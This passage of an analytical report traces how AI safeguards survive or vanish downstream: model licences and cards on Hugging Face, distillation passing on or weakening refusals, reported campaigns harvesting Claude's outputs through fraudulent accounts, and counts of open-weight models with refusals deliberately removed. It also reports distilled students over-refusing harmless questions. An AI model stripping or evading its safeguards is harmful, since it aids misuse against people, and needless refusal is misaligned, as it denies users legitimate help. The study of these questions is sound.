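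These licences prohibit similar things in different words. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) compared the texts by counting the pairs of consecutive words they share. Some licences were almost identical, and most shared at least 10 per cent of their word pairs with at least one other. An overlap of 10 per cent is weak evidence of copying, because legal English is full of stock phrases. For instance, BigScience forbids users to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while Meta forbids them to "engage in, promote, incite, or facilitate" harassment and bullying. Meta may have taken the idea from earlier licences, but it evidently didn't copy the wording.

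Smaller developers have a stronger reason to reuse existing text, which helps explain the identical policies that Klyman found. For *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues interviewed four people who had released projects under licences with such clauses. One said that writing a licence was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team lacked. The researchers later offered a website that assembles a licence from ten required clauses and 15 optional ones, and people used it to make 308 licences in 14 months.

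### How common these licences are

Behavioural-use licences spread quickly at first. On Hugging Face, McDuff and colleagues found RAIL licences on 1 per cent of licensed models in September 2022, 10 per cent in January 2023 and 24.0 per cent in January 2024. More image generators used them than any other type of model, mainly because of Stable Diffusion. In their 2025 paper, they reported a share of 12.1 per cent, apparently a fall of about half.

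In 2025 the researchers examined 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. They put open-source licences at 61.5 per cent. Both percentages must refer to the licensed models, as in 2024, because 61.5 per cent of all 1.7 million would be over a million models, more than the number with any licence.

The categories are less consistent. The 2024 figure leaves out 3,566 models under the Llama 2 licence, although that licence also restricts uses. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, used a broader category of machine-learning licences and found 19.0 per cent in April 2025.

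| Count | Licensed models | With use-restricting licences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024, RAIL only | 174,163 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| January 2024, RAIL and Llama 2 | 174,163 | 45,266 | 26.0% |
| April 2025, machine-learning licences | 605,367 | 114,797 | 19.0% |
| 2025, behavioural-use licences | almost 650,000 | about 78,000 | 12.1% |

On either 2025 count, the share of models with use restrictions fell even though their number rose considerably, because the number of permissively licensed models grew faster. Some developers also dropped use restrictions. DeepSeek, for example, put them on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. If most people who adapt a model keep its licence, one popular base model can change these percentages considerably without thousands of people forming an opinion about use restrictions.

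### Family trees of models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, measured how often adapters keep it. They collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew family trees from the links uploaders had declared between new models and their sources. Each tree starts with a base model, whose children are the models made directly from it, including small trained add-ons. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were direct children, and only two of those had children of their own. Some lines run to nearly 40 generations.

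Each model's record lists its licence, languages, task and other traits in a standard format. The researchers treated this record as a kind of DNA. To compare two records, they counted the terms in each, gave rare terms more weight and calculated how similar the results were. Records from the same model family were much more alike than random pairs, as one would expect.

Models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. If the changes were random, these siblings would usually differ more from each other than from the parent, because each would have its own changes. The result means that people who fine-tune models tend to make the same changes. For example, if two people each take a Gemma model and relabel it with Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, their models' licences match each other but not the parent's.

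For a single trait, Laufer and colleagues defined the mutation between a parent and child as

1 − (number of values they share ÷ number of different values they have between them).

If a parent model supports English, French and German and its child supports French, German and Spanish, they share two of the four languages between them, so the mutation is 0.5. A model has only one licence label, so the mutation is 0 if the label stays the same and 1 if it changes. The mutation rate is the average over all parent-child pairs.

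### What happens to the licence label

Of 320,065 inheritances from parent to child model, 14.98 per cent (about 48,000) changed licence. The original licence therefore usually persists through inertia, as do refusals stored in the weights.

Most licence changes followed a consistent order. For each pair of the 20 most common licences, the researchers checked which direction of change was more frequent, then found the order that best fitted the results. It matched 132 of the 140 directions and 84 per cent of individual changes, whereas random changes would have matched about half the time. Gemma's licence came first, followed by two Llama licences and two for image generators, with MIT ninth and Apache 2.0 thirteenth. When Gemma's licence was replaced, it was most often by Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts uses. The order is not a perfect scale from strict to permissive, since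 one of the OpenRAIL labels comes after Apache 2.0.

Laufer and colleagues infer that the pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. The overall rate of licence changes may understate how often restrictions disappear, because Apache 2.0 and MIT make up over 60 per cent of all reported licences, and a child model that keeps one of them has no use restrictions to drop. If a quarter of the parents had restrictive licences and all the changes happened among their children, about 60 per cent of those children would have changed licence. The paper doesn't give the figure for restrictive licences alone. Its data also cover only models whose uploaders declared a parent, so they miss people who hide where a model came from.

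The licence label on an adapted model doesn't show whether its developer complied with the original licence. Someone can leave "llama3" in the record, omit the licence text and use the model for harassment. A developer who relabels a BigScience model may still comply, because BigScience allows any licence that includes its restrictions. A plain MIT or Apache 2.0 licence doesn't include them, so a developer who switches to one would have to add them separately.

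Other traits changed in a consistent direction too. The listed task differed between parent and child models in 23 per cent of inheritances. Child models tended to have fewer listed languages than their parents, and increasingly only English.

### Shorter model cards

Derivatives lose documentation more visibly than they change licences. Where both a parent model and its derivative had model cards, the derivative's card was about half as long, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30 per cent of derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found this wording only in fine-tuned models and add-ons, which suggests that the software people use to make them writes part of the card.

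A shorter model card can be reasonable if it links to the parent model's card and describes only what has changed. However, fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the parent's safety results may no longer apply to the fine-tuned model. Copying the parent's whole card could therefore mislead users more than writing a short, accurate one.

Many parent models' cards contained little safety information to pass on. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 74 per cent had a section on training, but only 17.4 per cent had one on limitations and 15.4 per cent one on evaluation. Among the 100 most popular cards, 39 per cent had a limitations section and 47 per cent an evaluation section. Some developers did pass on warnings, for example by noting that their model might share the biases of BERT, the older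 language model they had started from.

Better model cards may also attract users. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately relative to similar models. This gives adapters a commercial reason to document their work, though many apparently still don't.

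By January 2026, nearly every popular model had a card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded models on the site:

| Document or content | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| Stated licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific content in the card | 75.2% |
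| Usage policy | 21.2% |

The third figure is generous, because the researchers detected safety content by searching for keywords. A card that only warns of "harmful content" may count even if nobody tested the model. How much a card covered depended on the developer and was almost unrelated to the model's popularity, so demand from users doesn't seem to be improving the cards. Chae and colleagues also found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other models influenced theirs, for example by supplying training data. As a result, someone adapting such a model can't tell which other models shaped its refusals.

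### From models to applications

The restrictions are lost much more often when programmers build a model into an application. For their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for popular models from Hugging Face. They checked that each program loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment, then compared the model's licence with the application's. In 128,568 of 362,424 cases, or 35.5 per cent, they judged that the application's licence violated the model's. In 84.9 per cent of these violations, the model had a machine-learning licence and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4 per cent of applications kept the machine-learning licence of the model they used.

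The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that an application must include the model's original terms even if its own code has a different licence. Under two older sets of compatibility rules, which were not designed for use restrictions, only 1.1 and 3.2 per cent of cases were violations. A programmer could also object that an MIT licence on an app covers the app's code and not a model that the app downloads separately. BigScience's paragraph 4 supports this objection, since it applies to agreements about the model and exempts accompanying code. Paragraph 5 weakens it, because anyone whose users use the model must still require them to follow the restrictions, and a licence file that never mentions the restrictions does not do this.

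Carelessness probably explains more of these cases than conflict between licences. The researchers calculated that programmers could resolve 86.4 per cent of the violations by choosing a different licence for the application. Copying the restrictions would therefore have been easy, but nobody was likely to reward programmers for doing it or complain if they didn't.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, found that models and applications labelled with a permissive licence often do not meet its terms. It covered only those labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, licences that allow almost any use but require people to keep the licence text and copyright notice. Of 4,077 models, 95.8 per cent lacked the full licence text. Even where a model had both the text and a notice, only 5.75 per cent of applications preserved the notice.

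These licences don't restrict use, so the audit doesn't measure how often people drop such restrictions. But if developers neglect the simplest requirements of the most familiar licences, some of the 85 per cent of child models that keep their parent's licence label must have been released in breach of its terms.

### Whether the terms are enforceable

Developers could in principle sue anyone who breaks a model licence, but Henderson and Lemley, two American scholars of computer science and law, doubt that they would win. A software licence usually works because the developer owns the copyright in the code. The licence permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them is copying without permission. BigCode relied on this mechanism when it made obeying the restrictions "a condition to the grants" in its licence.

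Developers may have no copyright in model weights to license, because the weights are numbers produced by automated training, and American copyright law requires a human author and doesn't protect purely functional things. A developer might argue instead that a user broke a contract, but a contract binds only the people who made it, and someone who downloads a relabelled copy from a stranger has no agreement with the original developer. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. Terms that ban competing models are weaker still, since competition law may invalidate them.

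The history of enforcement supports this scepticism. When LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting it, but gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the requests. At the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, although people were openly using Stable Diffusion to make the sexual images its licence prohibits. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that used open models in this way, but under state law. Companies that host their models can act without going to court, as OpenAI did in January 2024 when it banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

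Some developers make their position worse by publishing contradictory documents. Chae and colleagues note that Alibaba released most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but also published a separate usage policy, which the model cards don't mention. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights and doesn't restrict uses, so a user could argue that the licence overrides the policy. Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of the 500 models in the study.

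Henderson and Lemley do not entirely regret this, because companies can use the same kind of terms to intimidate researchers or block competitors. They would rather have legislators decide which uses to forbid. California has combined contract and legislation for AI labels. Its AI Transparency Act makes developers require by contract that licensees keep a system's ability to mark its output. A developer that learns of a breach must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the law itself then requires the licensee to stop using the system, whether or not anyone owns the weights.

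### Who follows the terms anyway

An unenforceable rule can still influence people who don't know it is unenforceable or don't want to pay to find out. A large company has money to lose, so its lawyers will usually copy a page of restrictions rather than risk the first court case over them. SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide*, part of the Korean company's advice on open-source software, states that anyone who fine-tunes BLOOM must apply the same or equivalent restrictions to the new model. The guide gives BigScience's licence as the reason, which makes this carry-over in the strict sense.

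However, this is only one company's guidance, and it doesn't show whether its engineers follow it. The audits of Hugging Face and GitHub don't separate companies with lawyers from students and hobbyists, so they can't show whether the companies comply more often. If the companies do, licences protect people mainly from careless uses of commercial products, because someone who sells fake nude images has little reason to follow the use restrictions in Attachment A.

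Chae and colleagues argue that norms can work without lawsuits if hosting sites make users acknowledge the rules and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. A host can also act without a clear rule, as Hugging Face did in 2022. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, describe how the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open language model on posts from a notoriously hateful section of 4chan, let the resulting bot post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face. The site had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the version visitors could try in their browsers, but the staff later blocked access completely. By then the model had been available for several days, and blocking the page did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

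## Refusals learned from another model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. Those answers may include refusals, so the student can pick up refusals without anyone deciding to keep them. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, only a large collection of its answers.

### How a student picks up refusals

Suppose a start-up downloads a language model that has been trained on a large amount of text but not trained as an assistant. The start-up collects 100,000 questions that people have asked ChatGPT, together with ChatGPT's answers. In 2,000 of these answers, ChatGPT declines a harmful request. The start-up only wants a helpful assistant, but nobody reads the data, so the refusals stay in.

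The start-up then trains its model to predict each answer one word at a time. For every word, the training program calculates a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word ChatGPT used, and adjusts the weights to lower the total. If ChatGPT answered a request for a phishing email with "Sorry" and the start-up's model gave that word a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. When training has raised the probability to 0.9, the penalty is 0.1. The program uses the same calculation for all answers, including refusals. The model learns which kinds of request tend to come before "Sorry", and it may decline similar requests that never appeared in the data.

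When a start-up trains a model on ChatGPT's outputs, the model can learn ChatGPT's refusals even though nobody at the start-up chose them. This is carry-over in the strict sense, because if ChatGPT had written a phishing email instead of refusing, the model would have learned to write it too. Developers often forbid such copying in their usage policies to protect themselves from competitors. If followers obeyed those bans, few refusals would spread this way.

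### Alpaca and Vicuna

Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models from March 2023, made distillation popular. Both started from Meta's LLaMA, which had not been trained to refuse requests. Researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by training LLaMA on 52,002 instructions with answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT. A group from several universities made Vicuna by training LLaMA on conversations that people had posted on ShareGPT, a website for sharing ChatGPT sessions, so the group didn't need to query ChatGPT itself.

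Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's outputs to open refusals and disclaimers with "As an AI language model". The phrase is good evidence of copying because Meta had gathered the training text for LLaMA, Vicuna's base model, before ChatGPT existed. It is weaker evidence for later models because ChatGPT's answers are now all over the web, so a developer can pick up the phrase by accident.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained LLaMA models on twelve instruction datasets, separately and in mixtures. One of their tests was ToxiGen, which measures how often a model produces hateful language about different groups of people when prompted to. The table gives the share of toxic outputs for models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

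| Training data added to LLaMA | Who wrote the answers | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Code-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 84.3% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 63.2% | 58.1% |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 77.2% | 41.2% |
| Open Assistant | People | 39.2% | 5.2% |
| ShareGPT | Various models, including ChatGPT | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | Mainly GPT-4 | 3.9% | 1.2% |
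| Tülu mixture | People and OpenAI models | 10.6% | 0.1% |

ChatGPT itself produced toxic text 27.7 per cent of the time and GPT-4 10.6 per cent, so the larger students trained on ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca and the Tülu mixture were much stricter than the models they learned from. Wang and colleagues suspect that the students overfitted, learning too crude a habit of refusing. OpenAI's models balance refusing against being helpful, whereas the students refused anything even moderately toxic. On a test about common misconceptions, the larger students also hedged more and declined more often to give an informative answer. A follower that trains its model on another model's outputs may end up stricter than the first deployer but worse at judging when to refuse.

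The choice of teacher model makes a large difference. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca contain the same number of instructions, but the larger model's toxic share was 58.1 per cent with text-davinci-003's answers and 1.2 per cent with GPT-4's. The source of the questions also matters. The toxic share was 41.2 per cent with Baize, which consists of conversations ChatGPT held with itself, and 2.5 per cent with ShareGPT. ShareGPT's conversations probably contain more refusals because real users ask for things ChatGPT refuses.

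Low toxicity doesn't prove that a student copied a teacher's refusals. Training on the Open Assistant answers, which volunteers wrote by hand, lowered the larger model's toxicity to 5.2 per cent. ToxiGen also measures toxic text, not refusals, so a student that gave a bland reply would score as well as one that declined.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, reached a similar result with a different test. They trained three models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, public chat servers and a research collection. The more of this data they used, the less toxic the models' outputs became, because the models learned to abstain much as ChatGPT does.

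The students didn't gain ChatGPT's knowledge in the same way. The largest answered 20 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly before this training and 15 per cent after it, compared with 31 per cent for ChatGPT. But they did copy its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also did so 13 per cent of the time, and the most heavily trained student 81 per cent. Refusing seems to spread as style does, perhaps because a student needs to know very little to refuse. Gudibande and colleagues point out that this saves a follower from paying people to write training examples, provided its underlying model is already good.

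Both studies measured toxic language. Neither tested whether the students would refuse to help someone make a weapon or break into a computer.

### Leaving the refusals out

A follower that notices the refusals can delete them from the data before training. ChatGPT's stock phrases made this easy in 2023. A volunteer removed the ShareGPT conversations that contained phrases such as "as an AI language model" and published the rest, which hobbyists used to train models that refused much less.

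A follower that wants the refusals can instead send a teacher model thousands of harmful requests and train on the replies, which is cheaper than hiring people to write them. Either way, a developer that looks at its data is again choosing whether to keep the default, and the commercial reasons for and against are the same as for copying any other safeguard.

### How harmless training can weaken refusals

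Alpaca and Vicuna started from a model that had no learned refusals. Many student models now start from models that already refuse harmful requests, and distillation can weaken those refusals even if the teacher is safe and the training data is harmless.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three pairs of open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The teachers had 7 to 9 billion parameters and the students 2 to 3 billion. Developers had already trained all six models to refuse harmful requests. The students learned from the teachers on about 15,000 ordinary tasks, and the researchers then measured how often the students complied with harmful requests from four standard tests.

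They also varied the format of the training data, using either plain text or a chat format with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on two of the tests.

| Student | Test | Before | After plain-text training | After chat-format training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
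| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

With the chat format, all three students became more compliant on all four tests. Plain text increased compliance less, but it also improved the students less at ordinary tasks, so a developer who wants the most useful student has a reason to choose the riskier chat format.

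The fine-tuning itself may matter more than the teacher. When Budathoki and colleagues trained the Gemma student without a teacher, using the chat format and the dataset's own answers, its SORRY-Bench figure rose to 53.2 per cent, slightly higher than with a teacher. But the teacher seemed to add to the damage for the Llama student, whose HarmBench figure was 22.5 per cent without a teacher and 39.8 per cent with one.

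Refusals can also become less accurate rather than simply rarer. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chat models with models that had learned to reason step by step, including some distilled from a stronger teacher. The distilled models refused 32 per cent of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5 per cent for the chat models. Yet in a test with harmful requests, their safety score (the share of attacks that failed) was about 20 per cent, against 80 per cent for the chat models. Toxicity hardly differed, at 20.3 and 17.7 per cent.

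Those figures don't necessarily show a loss of refusals. One of the distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was built from a mathematics model, not the chat model that Kini and colleagues compared it with, so it may never have had good refusals. If so, the result still counts against the idea that students reliably acquire refusals from a teacher, because DeepSeek's training evidently didn't supply them.

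### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer can't always tell from the training data what a student model will learn. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on the lists acquired the trait, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. The trait carried over when the teacher and student shared a base model.

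König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, looked for the same effect in refusals. They made two teacher models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, less likely to refuse, by several different amounts. They then had the teachers answer up to 1,000 harmless questions, trained students from the same model families on the answers, and tested the students on 100 harmful requests. For comparison, they trained other students on answers from the unaltered teachers.

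They calculated how much of the teacher's weakness reached the student as

(student of weakened teacher − student of normal teacher) ÷ (weakened teacher − normal teacher),

where each term is the number of harmful requests that succeeded. The most weakened Qwen teacher complied with 92, up from 4. Its student complied with 60, compared with 6 for the student of the normal teacher. The student had therefore absorbed 54/88, or 61 per cent, of the weakness. Llama students absorbed 25 to 32 per cent from the two weakest teachers but almost nothing from milder cases. When the Llama teacher complied with 45 requests, its student complied with only five.

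A follower could therefore inherit a weakness from answers that a reviewer would find nothing wrong with. But the teacher and student in these experiments came from the same model family, so we can infer little from them about what a Qwen model would learn from Claude. König and colleagues also didn't test whether an unusually strict teacher makes its students stricter.

Some traits spread much more easily than others. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small Qwen and Gemma models. It compared a broad trait, the knowledge a teacher model had gained by training on GPQA (a test of difficult science questions), with a narrow one, a habit of refusing any request that contained a secret trigger. The students' training data included neither the test questions nor the triggered refusals.

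| What the student learned from | Average GPQA score | Average refusals when the trigger was present |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before distillation) | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Teacher's number lists | 29.4% | 1.1% |
| Teacher's answers to ordinary tasks | 31.1% | 1.1% |
| Teacher's word probabilities on ordinary tasks | 31.1% | 57.5% |

The teachers refused 99 to 100 per cent of the triggered requests, but students trained only on their text learned almost none of this behaviour. The refusals transferred when students learned from the probability the teacher gave to each possible next word, and one such student refused 85.5 per cent of the triggered requests. Someone who uses a rival's hosted model normally gets its text but not its full probabilities.

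The result for knowledge is less certain than it looks from the averages. In a check on the smallest Qwen student, number lists from a teacher that had never trained on GPQA raised the score by 2 points, compared with 3.5 points for lists from the trained teacher. The 1.5-point difference is about three questions on a 198-question test. With ordinary answers instead of number lists, the gap was 5 points, which is more convincing.

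Ordinary refusals are also conditional, since they depend on a harmful request. If nobody sends the teacher such requests, its text gives a student little to learn about refusing. A secret trigger is an extreme case, however, because a student may already have some idea of what is harmful and could probably learn to refuse from far fewer examples than it would need for an arbitrary password.

### The campaigns against Claude

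Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it reported that the developers had used resellers.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
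| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and rewording of politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", but later in the same announcement said only that they are unlikely to retain safeguards. It gave no test results for either claim. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, also says that guardrails don't necessarily transfer, and concedes that outsiders find it difficult to measure even how much ability a campaign adds. Anthropic competes with the companies behind these models and used the announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so its claims need independent support.

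The accusations have since grown. By September Anthropic was reporting five distillation campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them by Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). That month the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese developers in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation at the end of the month, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

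The replies have mostly been about whether the companies copied and whether copying is wrong. In July an American official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered that Fable 5 had become public only two weeks before K3, too late to train a new model on it. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who saw no evidence for the accusation. Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim about Fable 5, but it doesn't address Anthropic's February account, which concerned older Claude models.

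China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper when it reported an earlier accusation in June, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). None of this shows whether the resulting models are less safe.

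### Testing the claim about safeguards

Anthropic is plainly right about its filters and account checks, which a student can't learn from Claude's answers.

For trained refusals, the best evidence for Anthropic's claim is its description of the traffic. The developers mostly wanted help with coding, tools and reasoning, and Anthropic's published example of a typical prompt is a request for careful data analysis. Claude would rarely refuse such requests, so its answers probably contained few refusals. This fits the 2023 results for Code-Alpaca, in which training on 20,022 coding examples from an OpenAI model left LLaMA about as toxic as before, or slightly more so. If a student model had already learned to refuse, the results of Budathoki and colleagues suggest that training on harmless tasks could weaken its refusals.

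Anthropic goes too far, however, if it means that the finished models have no safeguards. Developers usually train a model in several stages and can add their own refusals after distilling. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored topics. If so, DeepSeek used the first deployer's model to build a default that the first deployer had not chosen.

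To test the claim properly, someone would have to train two copies of the same model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and compare what they refuse. Anthropic has not published such a comparison, and the developers have not released the records that would make one possible. Testing the finished models alone wouldn't settle the question, because a low refusal rate could equally come from a developer's decision to make its model refuse less.

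### When refusals transfer

Refusals are most likely to transfer when a small team starts with an untrained model, wants a general assistant and uses a teacher model's conversations without filtering them. That was the situation in 2023, and the student models sometimes refused more than their teachers. A well-funded rival in 2026 is more likely to have its own assistant training and to want particular skills, so it collects answers in which refusals are rare. Its model may still refuse many requests, but probably because the company or its government wanted it to.

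Gudibande and colleagues found that training on broad ChatGPT conversations passed on its refusals but not its knowledge. When they instead used about 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in a factual test, the largest model they trained improved its score on that test from 20 to 27 per cent, close to ChatGPT's 31. This is a poor pattern for preventing serious misuse, because a follower that wants a dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software, would have the same reason to collect narrow, technical examples. The data that best transfers the skill is likely to contain few of the refusals that limited its use in the original model.

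## Open-weight models whose refusals have been removed

A company that distils a rival's model for a narrow skill tends not to copy its refusals. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets both the skill and the refusals, but can cheaply remove the refusals and publish the modified model.

### Counting stripped models

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the fullest count of deliberate removals. The AI security company searched Hugging Face in English, Chinese and Japanese for words that uploaders use to advertise missing safeguards. It then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results, and GPT-5 rejected 30 per cent as false matches. The rest, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which are small enough to run on ordinary computers. These figures are approximate because nobody compared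 GPT-5's decisions with a human's, and they exclude other hosting sites and private collections.

Up to October 2025, people published about 89 original models with their refusals removed each month. Over the next four and a half months, after a new tool automated the work, they published about 338 a month. The number of people or groups who had published at least one rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055, although 61 per cent of them published only one.

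People mostly remove refusals from whichever models are popular. Models of Chinese origin made up 1 per cent of new entries in early 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, mainly because of Alibaba's Qwen family. 10a Labs attributes the change to availability rather than to a preference for Chinese models. Among Western models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma together account for 69 per cent of the entries whose origin the researchers could identify. A developer's attitude to safety seems to make little difference to whether people remove refusals from its models.

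An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), addressed a different question and reached a larger number. It mapped how 17,104 language models on Hugging Face descended from one another and from particular training datasets. Starting with 1,218 models already labelled as uncensored, a program used these connections to identify 11,598 others that were probably uncensored too. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 of these, and all lacked safeguards.

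However, Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, whether someone had removed them or they had never existed. The most downloaded entry, with over 19 million downloads, is a base model that its developer released without any moderation, so no default was removed. Because the study's total includes both kinds of model, comparing it with the 10a Labs count can't show whether removing safeguards has become more or less common.

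Simpler counts rely on uploaders' labels. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, found in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models under the label for one common way of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 for July, using that label and two others.

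A model labelled "uncensored" may still refuse some requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) examined 8,608 model repositories and tested a selection of the altered models. According to 10a Labs, the tested models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests on average, so many still refused some of the time.

All these numbers are small compared with the roughly 700,000 language models that Hugging Face already held in June 2024, and 11,598 is less than 2 per cent of that total. Most people who adapt a model don't set out to remove its refusals, just as most leave its licence label unchanged. This inertia raises average coverage, but it doesn't improve the available model with the weakest safeguards.

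### Why copies outlast a takedown

When a hosting site deletes a stripped model, compressed copies often remain because other people have already published them under their own accounts, in several file formats and sometimes on other sites. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while the remaining originals averaged fewer than two.

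Most people who make compressed copies of these models did not remove the refusals themselves. Only 24 per cent of the producers who remove refusals also publish compressed versions, and some of the copiers take requests from users. A popular modified model can therefore keep spreading after its producer has lost interest or been banned.

Copying is also much more concentrated than stripping. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, so a host could probably achieve more by acting against a few copiers than by pursuing a thousand producers. One of the three, which had published 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since the researchers collected their data, but 10a Labs says that account's models still circulate as further copies. Another volunteer could compress the same originals again, and no host can delete files from people's own computers.

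Enforcement is harder when models spread between sites. Lin and colleagues found that 33 per cent of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to other leading platforms. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* also describes image models that users re-uploaded to Hugging Face after another site deleted them. Volunteers had built an index that matched the deleted models to their surviving copies.

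### What people do with them

Download counts are a poor measure of harm. They don't show what people asked a model to do, or whether they used it at all. Automated systems may download the same file repeatedly, while copies made from a friend's disk aren't counted. Some people download a base model to train it further, perhaps adding refusals of their own. Developers also can't monitor what people ask a downloaded model, because it can run without an internet connection.

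Published applications are better evidence because programmers usually describe what their applications are for. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, while security tools and document-processing software made up 16 per cent each. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, a quarter of the total, as explicitly malicious, meaning that they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards, and the other 1,232 as ambiguous.

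The last part of that definition is broad and might include an adult story generator that harms nobody. The study classed no application as harmless, so even a document tool counts as ambiguous. Most of the projects seem to have few users. Together they had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), an average of seven each. Only nine were dedicated malware generators.

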